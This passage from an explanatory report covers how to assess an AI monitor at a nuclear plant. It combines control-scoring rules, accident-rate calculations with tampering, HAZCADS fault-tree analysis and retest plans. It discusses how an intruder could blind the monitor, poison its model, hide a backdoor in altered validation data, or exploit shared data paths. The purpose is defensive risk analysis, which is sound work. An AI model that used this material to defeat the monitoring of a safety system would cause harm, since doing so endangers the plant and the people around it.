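strength of a defence = min(weakest mandatory control, strongest substitute)

Suppose the rules for protecting the monitor's threshold require access control, a change log, and either a signed settings file or approval by a second person. In an invented assessment, access control scores 0, the log 3, the signed file 3 and approval 0. The defence's strength is min(0, 3) = 0 because access control is mandatory, even though the four scores average 1.5. If this defence is essential against the attack, the program gives the attack the highest feasibility level, 3. Huang and colleagues proved with an automatic solver that strengthening a control never increases the feasibility the program assigns.

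They tested the rules on five open-source AI projects, covering 54 attack techniques. They then recalculated the results as if each project had raised up to eight of its controls to the top score. The total risk score fell by 7% to 18%, but in every project at least one technique stayed at the highest feasibility level. In KServe, a program that runs trained models for other software, 19 techniques were at that level both before and after. An owner who looked only at the total would miss that an attacker could still use any of these 19 techniques.

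Refusing all substitutes doesn't work either. When Huang and colleagues made every control mandatory, all five projects got the worst possible score before and after the improvements. A rule that every project fails gives owners no reason to fix anything and doesn't help a regulator tell careful applicants from careless ones.

The program always gives the same result for the same scores, but people assign the scores. Two assessors scored 15 controls in each of two projects. They agreed exactly on 18 of the 30 scores and differed by more than one level only once. Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences probably wouldn't change the results much. That seems optimistic, because in seven of the 12 disagreements one assessor gave a 0 and the other didn't, and a 0 for a mandatory control can push an attack straight to the highest level. The assessors usually disagreed about whether a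 written description of a practice was enough without a file showing that anyone enforced it. A stricter definition of acceptable evidence might resolve many of these cases.

The trial used only 15 of the framework's 62 controls, because the others leave no trace in a public code repository. It also assigned every attack the same impact. More importantly for a combined decision, the rules don't measure how well a model does its task.

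An assessor can combine the methods. A safety case can set out the whole argument, executable rules can check the parts that leave inspectable files, and the stakeholder's concerns can show which failures matter. In any combination, each of the three assessments needs its own minimum standard, so that a strong result in one can't make up for a failure in another. The minimum for performance has to be based on what happens when the monitor is wrong, because none of the four methods provides one.

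### From an accident rate to a required accuracy

Vilim and colleagues want to derive the sodium monitor's required accuracy from its effect on safety. For a plant with a monitor and a separate backup alarm, a simple version is

accidents per year = f × m × b

where f is the number of dangerous faults a year, m is the share the monitor misses, and b is the chance that the backup fails when needed. All the figures here are illustrative. With one fault every ten years, a monitor that misses 1% of faults and a backup that fails 10% of the time, the result is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one accident in 10,000 years.

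| Situation | Calculation | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works as tested | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Tampering blinds the monitor | 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Tampering also disables the backup | 0.1 × 1 × 1 | 0.1 |

The last two rates apply for as long as the tampering lasts. Blinding the monitor makes an accident 100 times as likely, and disabling the backup too makes it 1,000 times as likely. An attacker who can also cause the fault doesn't have to wait ten years for one, so the accident rate can exceed 0.1 a year.

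To find the required accuracy, the assessor fixes the acceptable accident rate, T, and solves for m:

m ≤ T / (f × b)

If T is 0.0001, the monitor may miss 1% of faults, and an applicant can demonstrate this with 299 independent trials and no misses. If the regulator lowers T to 0.00001, the limit falls to 0.1% and the applicant needs 2,995 such trials. Improving the backup may well be cheaper than running that many trials.

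This calculation leaves no room for tampering. Suppose an intruder blinds the monitor for a fraction q of the time, and faults are no more likely then than at other times. The condition becomes

f × b × [(1 − q) × m + q] ≤ T

If q is 0.5%, or nearly two days a year, the permitted miss rate falls from 1% to about 0.5%, and the applicant needs about twice as many trials. If q exceeds 1%, or about three and a half days a year, even a monitor that never misses a fault can't meet the target, so more accuracy testing would waste money.

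If the same intrusion also disables the backup, the limit is much tighter. Even with a perfect monitor, f × q must not exceed T, so q can be at most 0.1%, or less than nine hours a year. The plant could avoid this by giving the backup its own sensor and wiring, which would make the plant ten times as tolerant of intrusions without any change to the AI.

### Finding the failures that two safeguards share

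Multiplying m by b assumes that the monitor and the backup fail independently. Someone has to look for reasons why they might not, and a list of components that can break won't include all of them. One method for looking for these reasons is Hazard and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems (HAZCADS), which Sandia developed with the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation.

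*A New Look at Cyber Security for Nuclear Power Plants* (Williams, Wheeler and Turner, 2016) had already combined two forms of hazard analysis with IDART, Sandia's red-team method. *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) describes HAZCADS, which uses the same two hazard analyses.

One is fault tree analysis, in which engineers start with an accident and work backwards, using AND and OR, to the failures that could cause it. This produces a list of cut sets, combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident. In the example above, the only cut set combines a fault, a miss by the monitor and a failure of the backup.

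The other is systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which examines who or what controls each part of a plant and what information they act on. It can uncover accidents in which nothing breaks. Williams and Clark describe a controller that shuts a reactor down whenever pressure passes a limit, as its programmers intended. It does this even during start-up, when operators expect the pressure to pass that limit and consider it acceptable.

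HAZCADS joins the two in six steps:

1. Gather the plant's design documents and information about hazards.
2. Draw one diagram that combines the pipes and instruments with the computer network and shows what controls what.
3. List the control actions that would be hazardous, such as closing a valve at the wrong time.
4. Build an ordinary fault tree.
5. Add the hazardous control actions to the tree.
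6. Sort the resulting cut sets into physical, digital and mixed.

Williams and Clark tried this on a made-up but realistic system that supplies water to two steam generators. Either generator alone can remove enough heat, so the accident they analyzed was the loss of both. The ordinary fault tree had 36 cut sets. Adding the hazardous control actions raised the total to 256, made up of the original 36, 120 that mixed physical and digital failures, and 100 that were purely digital. In those 100, the plant loses its main feedwater without any pump or valve breaking.

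In a hypothetical arrangement, the sodium monitor and its backup alarm both fetch temperatures from the central data store. An analyst adds the hazardous action "the data store reports a normal temperature during a fault". This creates a cut set containing only the fault and the false reading, so the monitor's 1% and the backup's 10% failure probabilities do not reduce its probability. No accuracy test of the monitor or the backup would have revealed this cut set.

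A tree like this could also combine the three assessments. The performance assessment provides the monitor's miss rate. The other two show which hazardous actions an attacker could cause and what access the attacker would need. HAZCADS wasn't designed for learned models, so this use is untested. But the event "the monitor reports no fault when the trap is clogged" fits into the tree whether the cause is poor training data, a poisoned model or an edited file.

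Many of the 100 digital cut sets may depend on the same few controllers, so the number of cut sets doesn't measure risk. Williams and Clark found that eight of the system's 18 digital components played no part in the accident, and suggest that owners can concentrate their security work on the other ten. That finding applies only to this accident. A component that can't cause the loss of feedwater might still cause a different accident, so an owner should run the analysis for every serious accident before relaxing protection on any component.

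*Evaluation of Joint Cyber/Safety Risk in Nuclear Power Systems* (2022), another Sandia report, extended the method to the several systems that cool a boiling water reactor's core in an emergency. A matrix of the connections between these systems shows where one cause might disable more than one system. A successful attack changed the calculated accident probabilities much more for some systems than for others, which gives an owner a reason to protect those systems first. The report does not explain how an attacker would cause the shared failures. It also stresses that the analysis requires experts in both the method and the plant, so two teams with different knowledge could produce different trees.

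### Why people disagree about attack probabilities

An analyst can estimate f from the history of similar pumps. But past attacks are a poor guide to future ones because attackers change their plans when the owner improves a defence, and there are few public records of attacks on reactors. Williams and Clark deliberately assign no probabilities to their cut sets, and Huang and colleagues stress that a feasible attack isn't necessarily a likely one.

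Others think the numbers are worth estimating. *Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Cyber Security Risk Analysis in Nuclear Reactors* (2022) combines random component failures with a game in which attackers and plant operators respond to each other. A regulator with a target accident rate needs some figure for tampering, because leaving it out amounts to assuming it is zero. But the game's result depends on what the analyst believes about the attacker's aims, skills and resources. It can also go out of date quickly, for example when AI makes software flaws easier to find.

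The probabilities also depend on one another. According to the National Academies, the Air Force will have to rely on cyber defences to limit attacks on models by denying attackers access to data and queries. If those defences fail, poisoning a model becomes much easier. An analyst who estimates the two probabilities separately and multiplies them will therefore get too low a figure.

The assessor can use the arithmetic without predicting attacks by calculating how much tampering the plant can tolerate and then asking whether the evidence supports staying below that limit. With the shared data store, the limit was about nine hours a year. How many intrusions that allows depends on how quickly staff would notice one, which the assessor can measure. If they would take 30 days, the plant can tolerate one intrusion in about 82 years, which few owners could promise. If they would notice within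 a day, it can tolerate one in less than three years.

This still assumes that the attacker doesn't know when a fault is coming. An intruder who waits for a fault before blinding the monitor, or who causes one, can do the damage in minutes. *Evaluation of Joint Cyber/Safety Risk in Nuclear Power Systems* suggests a more modest use of numbers, in which analysts can adopt any threat model and use it to rank components by cyber risk. The ranking helps an owner decide what to protect first, though another threat model may change the order.

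### What to test again after a change

The three results also depend on each other over time. A performance test applies only to the model and settings tested. If an intruder may have replaced the model file in March, a test from February may no longer apply to the monitor. Tampering before the test is worse, because altered validation data can hide a backdoor, as on the uncrewed boat. The performance report should therefore identify the exact files tested, and the cybersecurity specialists should confirm that the plant runs those files and that nobody altered the test data.

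Legitimate changes can also invalidate results. Retraining produces a new model with its own errors and weaknesses. Someone may have poisoned the training data, and someone has to install the new model file. Even a security patch can affect all three assessments. A new version of a library might treat missing temperatures differently, which would change the miss rate and give an attacker a new way to hide a fault. The new version may also contain new flaws.

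Kapusta and colleagues want owners to reassess a system at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever unexpected risks emerge. To decide what to repeat, an assessor could keep an old result only if nothing it depended on has changed. The following examples apply this rule to common changes.

| Change | Performance | Model vulnerability | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining or recalibration | Repeat on locked test data and old faults | Check the source of the new data; repeat the most serious attacks | Check who could alter the data and whether the plant runs the approved file |
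| New alarm threshold | Repeat the tests for misses and false alarms | Try attacks that stay just below the new threshold | Confirm who approved the change and who can edit it |
| Security patch | Replay recorded data and compare the outputs | Repeat if the patch touches the model or its data processing | Confirm that the flaw is gone; check the new version |
| New defence for the model | Repeat in full | Repeat in full, with attacks adapted to the defence | Check the added software |
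| New sensor | Repeat in full | Attack it together with the existing sensors | Test its path to the monitor |
| New network connection | Keep, if the data and the program's timing are unchanged | Reconsider who can query the model or alter its inputs | Test every path that the connection opens |
| Drift in the plant's data | Repeat on recent data | Check whether an attacker could be causing the drift | Check the sensors and data store for tampering |
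| Signs of tampering | Set aside results that the tampering could have affected; repeat after restoring a trusted version | The same | Investigate first, then repeat |

For a security patch, the replay can be quick. If the old and new versions give identical outputs for 10,000 independent recorded inputs, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that they differ on fewer than about 0.03% of similar inputs. But an attacker won't choose inputs like the recorded ones, so the model-vulnerability specialists have to review the patch's code changes.

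New defences need the most care because they can make the monitor less accurate. Suppose a filter on the monitor's inputs stops all tampering but raises the miss rate from 1% to 2%. In the example with a separate backup, the filter lowers the accident rate only if an intruder would otherwise blind the monitor more than about 1% of the time. If the intruder could disable the backup too, that threshold falls to about 0.1%. In both cases the accident rate with the filter is 0.0002, twice the target, so the applicant would still have to reduce the misses or improve the backup. Working this out requires both the performance and the security results.

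A pre-agreed change plan like Claire's can settle many of these retests in advance if it covers the two security assessments as well as accuracy. Urgent patches are harder to plan for. Until the retest is done, the plant either runs software with a known flaw or relies on a version that nobody has assessed. For the sodium monitor, a third option is to install the patch and have technicians inspect the cold trap by hand until the results are in.
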